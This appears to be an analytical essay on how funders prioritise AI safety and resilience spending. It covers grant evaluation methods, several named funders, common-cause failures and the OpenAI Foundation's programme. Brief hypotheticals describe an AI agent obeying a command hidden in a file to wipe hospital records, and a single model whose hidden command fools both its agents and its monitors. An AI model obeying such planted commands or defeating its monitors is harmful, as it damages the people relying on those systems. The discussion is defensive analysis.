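80,000 Hours accepts part of this criticism. It regards neglect as a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as placing little value on the people it affects. An area may instead be neglected because researchers tried it and found no way forward.

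*Neglectedness is overrated* goes further and argues for joining popular movements that already have momentum. It points to a campaign in which Quakers allied with evangelical Christians, and credits the success to sustained collective action. One reader replied that because time and money are limited, extra effort on a popular cause has to do more good than it would in a more neglected one, and that the usual view doesn't claim such effort is wasted. The reply seems to me to describe the choice correctly, but it doesn't settle which cause would benefit more from the effort.

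### Estimating the value of a grant directly

In *Evaluation Frameworks*, Dickens (2016) argues that importance, neglectedness and tractability are proxies for the marginal effect of a donation, and that funders should estimate the effect itself once they know enough. These factors describe problems, whereas donors usually pay for particular solutions. Dickens would start from what a project has achieved, adjust for the strength of the evidence, and then ask whether new money would do as much as earlier money. He used a looser version of this method to assess a charity that raises money for other charities.

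A direct estimate for the sandbox grant needs only two figures, the $5 million cost and the $6 million of harm averted. The funder doesn't have to know the size of the whole problem or the existing budget, or assume how returns change as spending grows.

In a reply to Dickens, 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are better for solutions with a track record. It recommends assessing the problem area and the team's quality when the area or the organisation is new. It adds that donors fund organisations, which may drop one project and start another. If the organisation works in a promising area, its next project is more likely to be good. A funder who stays in one area also builds up knowledge that helps with later grants.

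Most AI safety research falls between these cases. A company that already sells backup tools can show how often they work, but a team that hopes to detect deception in future systems has no comparable record. Funders can reasonably use the three factors to choose which areas to look at, and then make direct estimates for the proposals they receive. When the direct estimate is little more than a guess, a rough score for the area may be just as informative.

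### Paying to find out

A grant has *value of information* if its result could change a later decision. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Spending it on better monitoring would certainly avert $12 million of harm. Spending it on a new type of deception detector has a 25% chance of averting $40 million of harm and a 75% chance of averting none, so the expected benefit is $10 million, and monitoring ranks first.

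A $1 million pilot could show whether the detector works. If it does, the remaining $9 million averts $36 million of harm. If it doesn't, the funder spends the $9 million on monitoring and averts $10.8 million. The expected benefit is

0.25 × $36 million + 0.75 × $10.8 million = $17.1 million

which beats spending everything on monitoring by $5.1 million, even though the pilot itself averts no harm.

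If the pilot gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not the detector works, the expected benefit falls to about $14.2 million, which is still above $12 million. But if a working detector would avert only $11 million, the pilot would be worthless, because the funder would choose monitoring whatever the result.

80,000 Hours sees this as a reason to try problems that nobody has worked on, since they could turn out to be easier than people think. The argument is weaker for research that takes ten years to produce an answer, because the funder may have to commit most of the money before then.

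### Hedging between views of the risk

A pilot won't settle every disagreement about AI. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two views: that most of the danger comes from AI systems that escape human control, and that most of it comes from people who misuse obedient systems. The table shows how many units of harm the funder's budget would prevent.

| How the funder spends the budget | If loss of control is the main danger | If misuse is the main danger | Average |
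|---|---|---|---|
| All on control research | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| All on research against misuse | 5 | 80 | 42.5 |
| Half on each, constant returns | 52.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Half on each, diminishing returns | 73.5 | 59.5 | 66.5 |

With constant returns, splitting the budget lowers the average result by 5 units compared with spending it all on control, but raises the worst result from 5 units to 42.5. A cautious funder might accept that tradeoff. The last row assumes that spending half the budget on an area does 70% as much good there as spending all of it. Splitting then gives the best average as well, so even a funder with no aversion to risk should do it.

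The calculation needs a common unit, which incompatible views may not have. If some people count the suffering of AI systems and others deny that these systems can suffer, their estimates can't be meaningfully averaged. Averaging them anyway would give nearly the whole budget to the view with the largest claimed stakes, however few people found it convincing. A funder can avoid this by giving the supporters of each view a fixed share to spend. But the groups may then work against each other, for example if one publishes tests of dangerous abilities and another thinks that publishing them spreads the danger.

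### How funders and laboratories divide their budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, comes closest to the calculations above. For each application, its evaluators specify how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding (a marginal value function). Suppose an evaluator rates the first $100,000 for one group at 10 points per dollar and anything after that at 4, and rates another group at 6 throughout. The first group gets its $100,000, and the next dollar goes to the second group. Tallinn draws up similar functions for how much to rely on each evaluator, and he can adjust the final amounts.

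In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had six evaluators in its main track, three in a track that looked particularly for work on fairness and three in a track that looked particularly for work on freedom (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The process also included a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's functions. Together they recommended $34.33 million.

This procedure hedges between evaluators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, got $1,561,000 from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the simulated average. SecureDNA, which works on screening DNA orders, got $1,423,000 from the main track, $77,000 from the freedom track and nothing from the average. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. One enthusiastic group of evaluators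 can therefore fund a project that the others wouldn't. The zeros may overstate the disagreement, though, because an evaluator has little reason to add money where others have already given enough.

The Fund had expected to distribute $2–4 million through the freedom track, but the track's three evaluators recommended $13.99 million. Only $1.11 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The Fund explains that evaluators often crossed track boundaries, so the track totals are weak evidence of which problems received the money.

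The same functions show where more money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates funding increases of $5 million and $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, would get $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. A single ranking couldn't show this reversal. The results for the $15 million increase are less certain, because the fund's organisers had to extrapolate how far Tallinn would rely on each evaluator.

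For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set separate budgets in advance, partly to support work that earlier rounds may have missed. It planned $10–20 million for the main track and $2–4 million each for freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Fixed budgets protect these causes from competition with AI projects, but they prevent evaluators from moving money elsewhere if one theme attracts weak applications.

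Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, took a less numerical approach in its 2025 call for technical safety research. Its guide in effect sorts 21 research areas into three ranks (Open Philanthropy, 2025). A star marks the favourites, which include jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, a dagger marks areas where proposals face a high bar, and the rest are unmarked. *A Call for AI Safety Research* states that the list favours areas the funder's grant evaluators know and isn't meant as an objective ranking of importance. This is a reasonable way to choose grants, since evaluators make better decisions in fields they understand, but other funders shouldn't copy the stars as if they measured expected harm.

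Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough, without fixing an amount for each area beforehand (*Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, 2025). It called the programme "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand for funding there was. Applicants needed only a 300-word expression of interest, so groups it didn't already know could come forward with little effort.

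Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* (2026) divides its call into three aims: understanding misalignment, measuring and correcting it, and both overseeing systems with superhuman abilities and addressing the risks of several systems interacting. Schmidt Sciences offers grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1–5 million or more, and is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger ones. This preference makes sense if a few large projects can achieve what many small ones can't, though the logarithmic curve implies the opposite.

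Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, meaning those that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because Google DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes and considers structural risks harder for a single developer to address. The first reason is about likelihood and the second about tractability, so the choice doesn't imply that a structural failure would do less harm.

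The UK AI Security Institute divides its research between assessing how large the dangers of AI are and reducing them. It studies how AI could help with cyberattacks, crime and dangerous science, and how systems might act outside human control. It also works on safeguards, control and alignment. This division makes sense for a body that also has to advise a government.

All of these bodies explain their priorities at least in broad terms, but their published documents use descriptions, stars or dollar amounts more than scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement, for example, gives the amount each track recommended for each organisation, but not the marginal value functions behind it. An outsider can see that the main track preferred SecureDNA to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but can't tell whether its evaluators expected more harm from engineered diseases or thought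 SecureDNA needed the money more.

### Where the money is going

Data on funding by failure mode are scarce. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round by the problems described on their websites, and estimates that 86% of the money (about $29.5 million) went to AI and 7% (about $2.4 million) to biosecurity. The AI category includes everything from mathematical research to journalism, so the figures can't show how much went to preventing cyberattacks or loss of control.

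Adding up funders' announcements would also count some money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several bodies, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund with more than $10 million from four AI developers and several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Double counting makes a field look more crowded than it is, so estimates of neglectedness need to trace each dollar from donor to project.

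Spending is also growing quickly. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its donations this year, Macroscopic is more than tripling its own, and Longview appears to have tripled its donations already. The OpenAI Foundation is about to start giving large sums. If total spending on an area doubles and returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar there halves. On 80,000 Hours' scale, that is a drop of only 0.6 points, too little to matter in a comparison of broad problems. In the example with three failure modes, however, if others doubled their spending on cyberattacks from 80 to 160 units, the funder's best grant to that area would fall from 28 units to zero.

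Grantmakers may be scarcer than money. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and assess projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, which is a reason to stress the shortage.

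If the shortage is real, funders should also compare grants by the good they do per hour of assessment. Suppose a $5 million grant averts $6 million of harm, a $100,000 grant averts $200,000, and each takes a month to assess. The small grant does more good per dollar, but the large one does 30 times as much good per month of the grantmaker's time. A funder with plenty of money and one grantmaker should choose the large grant.

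## The case for funding resilience and robustness separately

Some useful grants address several failure modes at once. Good backups would help a hospital whether an AI agent deleted its records, a criminal encrypted them or a flood destroyed its servers. A foundation with one team for AI agents and another for cybercrime might find that neither wants to pay for backups. Some researchers and funders therefore want robustness and resilience funded separately from work on specific failure modes.

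*Robustness* is the ability to keep working correctly under disturbance or attack. An AI model is robust if it ignores a command an outsider has hidden in a file. An institution can be robust too. If a hospital requires two employees to approve every mass deletion, an agent that obeys the hidden command still can't wipe the records. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb a failure, recover from it and adapt. A society is resilient if neighbouring hospitals can treat the patients while specialists restore the data, even if the records are wiped anyway.

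Funders don't all use the words this way. *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba's essay on the OpenAI Foundation's plans, counts the safety of AI models as part of resilience. With a definition that broad, a resilience budget could go entirely to research that funders already support under other names.

The argument for a separate budget has four premises:

1. Every list of failure modes is incomplete.
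2. Some defences work against many failure modes, including ones that nobody has listed.
3. Funders who score failure modes one at a time undervalue such defences.
4. Other funders don't pay for enough of them.

### Missing failure modes and broad defences

Lists of failure modes are almost certainly incomplete. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes *unseen* risks, where a small group doesn't know that its new activity could cause harm, and *latent* risks, where a large population doesn't know that a common practice could. Asbestos was a latent risk because people used it widely before learning that it caused disease. AI lists have gaps too, as about 13% of the risks in the AI Risk Repository's 2025 edition didn't fit its taxonomy.

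The added value of a defence that also covers unlisted failures depends on how much harm those failures would cause, which nobody can measure. Suppose the listed failures have a total expected harm of 100 units and the unlisted ones 20. A defence that reduces the harm from every failure by 5% then prevents 6 units, compared with 5 from the listed failures alone. This gain is modest, and it would be large only if the list missed most of the expected harm. A funder can also pay people to look for unlisted failures, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend.

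Zaremba favours one kind of broad defence, biosecurity measures that don't depend on the pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These could slow an airborne disease whether it came from a terrorist using an AI system, a laboratory accident or an animal, and they would work against a virus nobody had listed as a threat. They would do nothing about contaminated food. A broad defence can therefore work against many failures that spread or do damage in the same way and still not help with others.

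Defences can also conflict. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of where people would be safest from seven kinds of global catastrophe, found no place resilient to all of them. It identified several factors that help against many risks, including isolation, self-sufficiency and good governance, but many of these are in tension with one another. Similarly, extra copies of the hospital's records protect against deletion but give thieves more places to steal from. A funder should therefore estimate the harm a broad defence might cause as well as the harm it prevents.

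### A defence that loses in every row

Suppose a list has 24 failure modes with a total expected harm of 100 units, and the largest accounts for 10. With $5 million, a funder can either halve the harm from the largest or buy a defence that cuts the harm from every failure mode by 5%. Both options prevent 5 units of expected harm.

The specific project prevents 5 units of harm from the largest failure mode, and the broad defence prevents only 0.5. The other 23 failure modes average about 3.9 units each, so the broad defence would prevent an average of about 0.2 units from each. If the team responsible for each failure mode has to justify the full $5 million from its own results, no team will fund the broad defence.

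A funder could instead add up each project's benefits across all the rows, as the earlier formula for the value of a research area does. Both projects then score 5, so the arithmetic doesn't require a separate budget. A separate budget could even make the funder worse off by forcing it to spend on resilience when a specific project would prevent more harm.

The sum is hard to do in practice because it needs 24 estimates of small effects, and an expert who rounds anything under 10% down to zero will give the broad defence a total of zero. It may be easier to ask directly what share of the total harm the defence would prevent. The funder can also add a row for unlisted failures, and neither remedy requires separate funding.

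The teams could also share the cost in proportion to their benefits. The team with the largest failure mode would pay $500,000 and prevent 0.5 units, the same rate as for its specific project. But 24 teams would have to agree on the shares, and a separate budget avoids that negotiation. The case for a separate budget is therefore administrative, and it is fairly strong for a large foundation with specialised teams but weak for a small one where the same person reads every proposal.

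### Do other funders pay too little?

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observe that most work on the risks of advanced AI tries to change which capabilities developers build and who gets access to them, and that much less of it prepares society for capabilities that are already widespread. They compare this with climate policy, where the OECD estimates that 27% of finance goes to adaptation and the rest mostly to cutting emissions. Climate policy thus devotes substantial sums to adaptation, but the comparison doesn't show what share would be right for AI.

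Resilience is likely to receive too little funding. Companies have less incentive to pay for cleaner air in public buildings, which benefits everyone, than to secure their own networks, where they capture much of the benefit themselves. Zaremba points out that large companies can afford strong cybersecurity, but organisations with less money will struggle to adopt new defences in time.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because the executive branch can do it alone. This plausibly explains weak federal action, but other governments may do better. The UK's AI Security Institute has a societal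 resilience team, and the institute's *Navigating the uncharted* justifies the team partly by saying that government can study questions and develop remedies that might otherwise get no attention.

If other funders spend too little on resilience, that is a reason to give it larger grants, but it does not by itself justify a separate budget. A funder who estimates marginal value correctly will already give resilience more money.

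### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences against human extinction into three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. They use "resilience" in a narrower sense than the one above, since theirs concerns the survival of the species.

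Let c be the probability that a given danger causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving c, g or e would halve p. Prevention would have to lower c by 10 percentage points to do this, whereas e would have to fall by only 2.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare proportional reductions and ask which layer's failure probability they can halve the most times with the same money.

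The answer depends on the danger. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Money would do more good if spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies. An epidemic grows over weeks, so an early response is much more valuable.

When all three layers have a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour spending on each, though a funder with a small budget may do better to concentrate on one. The model also covers only one danger, or one fixed group of dangers, at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that it doesn't show how to divide money between dangers, so a funder can't use it to decide how large a resilience budget should be.

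How much to spend on each layer also depends on the funder's goal. If a funder wants to prevent an epidemic that kills 5 million people, the last layer doesn't help, because humanity would survive anyway. Someone who counts all deaths should spend more on prevention and response than someone who counts only extinction.

### When one event defeats every layer

Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time let through

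0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of dangers. Now add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all three layers. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

which is about 50 times as much. Halving one layer's own failure rate, from 10% to 5%, lowers the total only from 5.095% to 5.048%, so it removes less than 1% of the risk. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure removes about 49%.

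Many common causes are ordinary. A hospital might use the same AI model to run its agents, monitor them and check its backups, so one hidden command could fool all three. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, warns that when many applications depend on one model, attackers can exploit the same weakness in all of them. It gives the example of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing plans for handling a power cut on computers.

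A separate disaster can also weaken defences. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken defences against many dangers *risk factors*. Poor international cooperation is one, and regional wars can make it worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar is better spent on specific dangers or on risk factors.

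The formula p = c × g × e still holds when failures have a common cause, because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed. It is a mistake to multiply failure rates estimated for each layer in normal conditions. In the example, each layer fails about 14.5% of the time once the common cause is included, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.3% instead of the correct 5.1%.

Common causes are a better argument for a separate team than broad defences are. A shared password or a shared AI model isn't a failure mode and may have no row in the ranking, so teams that each study one row can all miss it, and someone has to look across the rows. But the 5% in the example is hard to estimate in practice, and a team whose budget depends on it has a reason to guess high.

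### Adapting society to AI

Bernardi and colleagues apply a similar idea to harms smaller than extinction. They trace a chain from the development of an AI capability to its spread, its harmful use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into revealing their passwords. The initial harm is the theft of secret documents. The wider impact comes when a foreign government buys them and copies a weapon.

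Changing the AI model or restricting access to it acts on the first two links. *Adaptation* takes the capability and its spread as given, and acts on later links. The manufacturer could make its employees' contact details harder to find (*avoidance*), train employees to recognise false emails (*defence*) or keep misleading documents on its servers so that a thief learns less (*remedy*). The table gives some of the paper's other examples.

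| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Detect AI-generated content | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Agree internationally to prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses | Give hospitals backup power |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation until systems prove trustworthy | Require human oversight of certain decisions | Remove harmful systems from critical roles |

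Bernardi and colleagues offer these as prompts for ideas and make no claims about how well they would work. Their case for adaptation rests mainly on falling costs. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can train a given capability, controlling all of them becomes impractical. Some will release models without safeguards, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models. Restrictions meant to stop criminals from misusing a capability also stop students and scientists from using it.

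This is a good reason to expect adaptation to become more valuable for capabilities that have already spread. It applies less to the newest ones, which only a few companies can build. For those, Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that society has time to prepare.

One definition of resilience is society's capacity to adapt. A resilient society continually identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures the results. A funder who accepts this definition would pay for incident reporting and independent assessment as well as backups. The benefits of reporting and assessment extend to failures that nobody has listed yet, but those benefits are even harder to estimate.

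### Resilience when people disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience partly because they doubt that experts will ever agree about AI. They see AI as a powerful but normal technology that will spread through society gradually, while others expect a superintelligence that could escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject using probability estimates to settle this disagreement, for much the same reasons given earlier against extinction forecasts. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong.

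They sort resilience measures into four groups and describe three as "no regret" policies:

- protecting foundations of democracy such as a free press
- building expertise in government and funding research on risks
- developing early warnings, defences against known risks and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group of resilience measures includes open releases of AI models and competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Funding all four groups therefore means taking a side between the two views, and a funder who wants to avoid that would leave out the fourth.

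A policy can also be harmless without being the best use of money. A legislature can both protect whistleblowers and restrict dangerous models, but money spent on early warnings can't be spent on research into controlling AI. In the earlier example of hedging between loss of control and misuse, splitting the budget prevented 66.5 units of harm on average. A resilience programme that worked equally well under both views would deserve the whole budget only if it prevented more than that.

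*AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous. Agreement between opponents is useful evidence that the case for a measure doesn't depend on one theory of AI, though they may still disagree about how much to spend on it.

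### Resilient foods and AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to compare the two kinds of spending. It compares AI safety research with preparations to produce foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Smoke from a nuclear war could block the sun for years, and by one estimate about 90% of the survivors would starve with the world's current food stores.

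The comparison uses two versions of a Monte Carlo model. One draws partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses Sandberg's own estimates. The table gives the means of some important inputs.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
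| Share lost after a 10% fall in food production | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss from war that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |

For AI, both versions assume that about 500 safety researchers will be working by the time dangerous systems arrive, at about $6 million per career, or $3 billion in total. Doubling that work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes on average, with a range from 0.1% to 10%.

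In the survey version, the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does six times as much good as an extra dollar for AI safety, with an 84% probability of being the better use of money. For the next dollar spent now, the ratio is 400 and the probability 98%. Sandberg's version gives a ratio of 3 for the 100 millionth dollar and 100 for the next dollar, with probabilities of 93% and 99%. The ratios for the next dollar are so high largely because the model assumes logarithmic returns and less than $1 million had gone directly to this work. The lower ratios are more relevant to a funder considering a large programme.

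The two versions reach the same conclusion although they differ by a factor of more than 400 on the effects of a 10% fall in food production. However, they use the same AI estimates, which makes their agreement less reassuring. If doubling AI safety work would avert 30% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, the sixfold advantage of resilient foods would become a disadvantage. Only a quarter of the 32 researchers sent the survey replied, including two of the paper's own authors. All four authors have links to research on resilient foods, though two have also published on AI safety.

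The result also depends on when advanced AI arrives. Denkenberger and colleagues expect it either to destroy humanity or to provide much better ways to survive a food crisis, and in both cases the preparations lose their value. The survey version assumes the preparations remain useful for 20 years on average, and Sandberg's assumes about 75. If they were useful for only ten years, the ratio for the 100 millionth dollar would fall from 6 to about 3 in the survey version and from 3 to about 0.4 in Sandberg's, assuming the benefit is proportional to time and the AI estimates stay the same.

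In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger and colleagues found that their conclusion reversed only if three to five of the most important inputs had pessimistic values at once. They add that the extreme difficulty of predicting humanity's long-run future greatly reduces their overall confidence. *The Unjournal*, a project that arranges public evaluations of research, had three experts review the paper. One found the results hard to interpret, and Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they didn't mean to move money away from AI safety.

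A companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, has weaker results. It estimates a 50–88% probability that spending about $40 million on preparing for a collapse of electricity or industry would do more good than spending it on AI safety. It still concludes that AI safety is more important overall and should get more total funding. Together, the studies make a reasonable case for starting small resilience programmes in areas that hardly anyone funds, but not for moving most of an AI safety budget to resilience.

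### Disasters without recovery

Resilience is of little use if nobody survives to recover. Denkenberger and colleagues themselves treat an AI catastrophe as likely to cause extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain that AI could be worse here than a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact, because a hostile AI system might anticipate survivors' plans and deliberately try to reach them.

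A resilience programme is worth much less if most of the expected harm comes from outcomes that allow no recovery. Suppose such outcomes account for 60 of 100 units of expected harm. A programme that improves recovery and cuts the other 40 units by 5% prevents 2 units, whereas it would prevent 5 if recovery were always possible. This objection is weaker against robust institutions, which can stop a failure before it becomes a catastrophe.

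Recovery from smaller disasters might also help indirectly. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources and be better coordinated when it faces a greater one. That seems likely for a pandemic followed by a war, but it is less convincing for an AI system that takes control within days, since there would be no time to use the extra resources.

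### Weaker prevention

Preparing for a disaster can make people less careful about avoiding it, which economists call *moral hazard*. An AI company might release a risky model earlier because it expects hospitals and banks to cope. Even a small effect could matter. If a broad defence cuts the harm from every failure by 5%, a 5.3% rise in the number of failures cancels the benefit.

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate moral hazard for nuclear war. In the 1980s, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a global famine, and Mikhail Gorbachev later gave this as a reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. If resilient foods made famine less likely, governments might keep more weapons. Denkenberger's team assumed that the warnings raised the expected death toll about tenfold and that the resulting cuts in weapons lowered the potential damage by about 10%. They calculated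 from this that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of resilient foods by about 1%. The survey version uses 4% to allow for error, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%. Both figures rest mainly on one historical episode with several possible causes, so they can't show how AI companies would behave.

Relying on prevention can weaken other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands draw attention away from protecting the systems that attackers would target. If someone steals a model, society is less prepared. Funding defences could also create moral hazard by making developers less careful, but a funder can limit this by paying for defences that protect bystanders without reducing the developer's losses. For example, cleaner air in schools doesn't lower the damages a company might owe if its model helped a terrorist.

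### Results that are hard to measure

A funder may never find out whether a resilience grant worked, because the disaster it prepares for may not happen. Bernardi and colleagues note that even when harm occurs, AI's role is often indirect and much harder to trace than tobacco's role in disease. AISI deals with this by choosing harms it thinks it can track and mitigate, such as fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots. This makes progress easier to check but favours frequent harms over rare disasters.

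Drills provide some evidence of resilience. A hospital can switch off its record system for an hour, count how many patients it can still treat and time how long it takes to restore the data. If a grant cuts the restoration time from five days to one, the hospital has become more resilient, but the expected harm averted still depends on how often such failures happen and whether a real attack would also disable the backups.

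Weak measurement is a particular problem when resilience has its own budget, because resilience projects then compete only with one another. A poor programme could continue for years if the alternatives in the same budget were no better. To limit this risk, the funder could set aside the money for three years, require drills before and after each grant, and then compare the estimated total benefit with that of spending the same sum on specific failure modes.

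## Programmes and proposals that fund resilience explicitly

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both set aside money specifically for resilience, though AISI sets aside much less. They mean different things by "resilience", and both justified their priorities with general reasons rather than a published ranking of failure modes.

### The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme

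In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year on health, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience work, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). By early June, Zaremba and his colleagues were finalising more than $130 million in grants, about 17 times what the nonprofit gave to all causes in 2024. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that an earlier promise of $25 billion for similar causes had no time frame.

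The programme covers four areas:

- biosecurity, including limits on access to dangerous materials, early detection of outbreaks, and protective equipment and medicines
- cybersecurity, especially for important organisations that can't afford strong defences
- model safety, including independent evaluators, ways to check that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research
- young people, starting with independent research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development

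Zaremba writes that these areas combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". This covers severity, timing and perhaps tractability, but he gives no probabilities and doesn't explain why other dangers, such as a financial crash, ranked lower. He also counts AI's economic effects as part of resilience, but the Foundation handles them in a separate programme.

His main argument is historical. Fire burned down cities until people developed hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders until people introduced insulated wires, safety standards and independent testing bodies. These examples support spending on protection in general, but a funder can't use them to choose between cleaner indoor air and research on teenagers.

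Outsiders can't yet judge the programme by its grants. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's June essay as the latest news on AI resilience. On 5 November, none of the ten headlines on its news page announced a resilience grant. The Foundation may have paid grants without publicising them, but it has been more open about health. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some of the recipients. Without a similar list for resilience, outsiders can't tell how the Foundation is dividing the $130 million among the four areas.

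### Is model safety resilience?

Most of the work Zaremba describes under model safety would count elsewhere as prevention or robustness, though independent evaluation also helps society adapt to new risks.

OpenAI distinguishes safety from resilience differently than the Foundation does. The *OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026), published at about the same time, puts the safety of advanced models and of young people under "Safety", although both are among the Foundation's four resilience areas. The agenda's section on AI resilience covers education, the workforce and deepfakes.

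These labels affect estimates of how neglected an area is. If the Foundation divided $130 million equally among its four areas, model safety would get $32.5 million and the other three would get $97.5 million in total. A researcher who doesn't regard model safety as resilience but still counts the full $130 million would overstate resilience funding by a third, and might also miss the $32.5 million of new money for model safety.

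### A funder that owns a quarter of the company

The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the company's 2025 restructuring. A 1% fall in that value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, ten times the total of the resilience grants it was finalising in June. The Foundation therefore has a conflict of interest when it pays for independent evaluations of AI models, because a damaging result could lower the value of its stake. The conflict matters less for grants to improve indoor air.

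Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of OpenAI. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. His appointment met the minimum set by the restructuring agreement, which required the Foundation to add one director who wasn't on the company's board within a year. The website argues that the overlap makes it unrealistic to expect the nonprofit's mission to come before profit. Its count is easy to check, but it doesn't show that the overlap has influenced any particular grant.

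Some of the resilience money might also return to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* lists a job, linked to the resilience team, that includes managing a partnership with OpenAI for access to models and computing power. The same employee would negotiate with other suppliers, so the Foundation need not buy from its own company. If the Foundation published the prices it pays, outsiders could check whether it got a fair deal.

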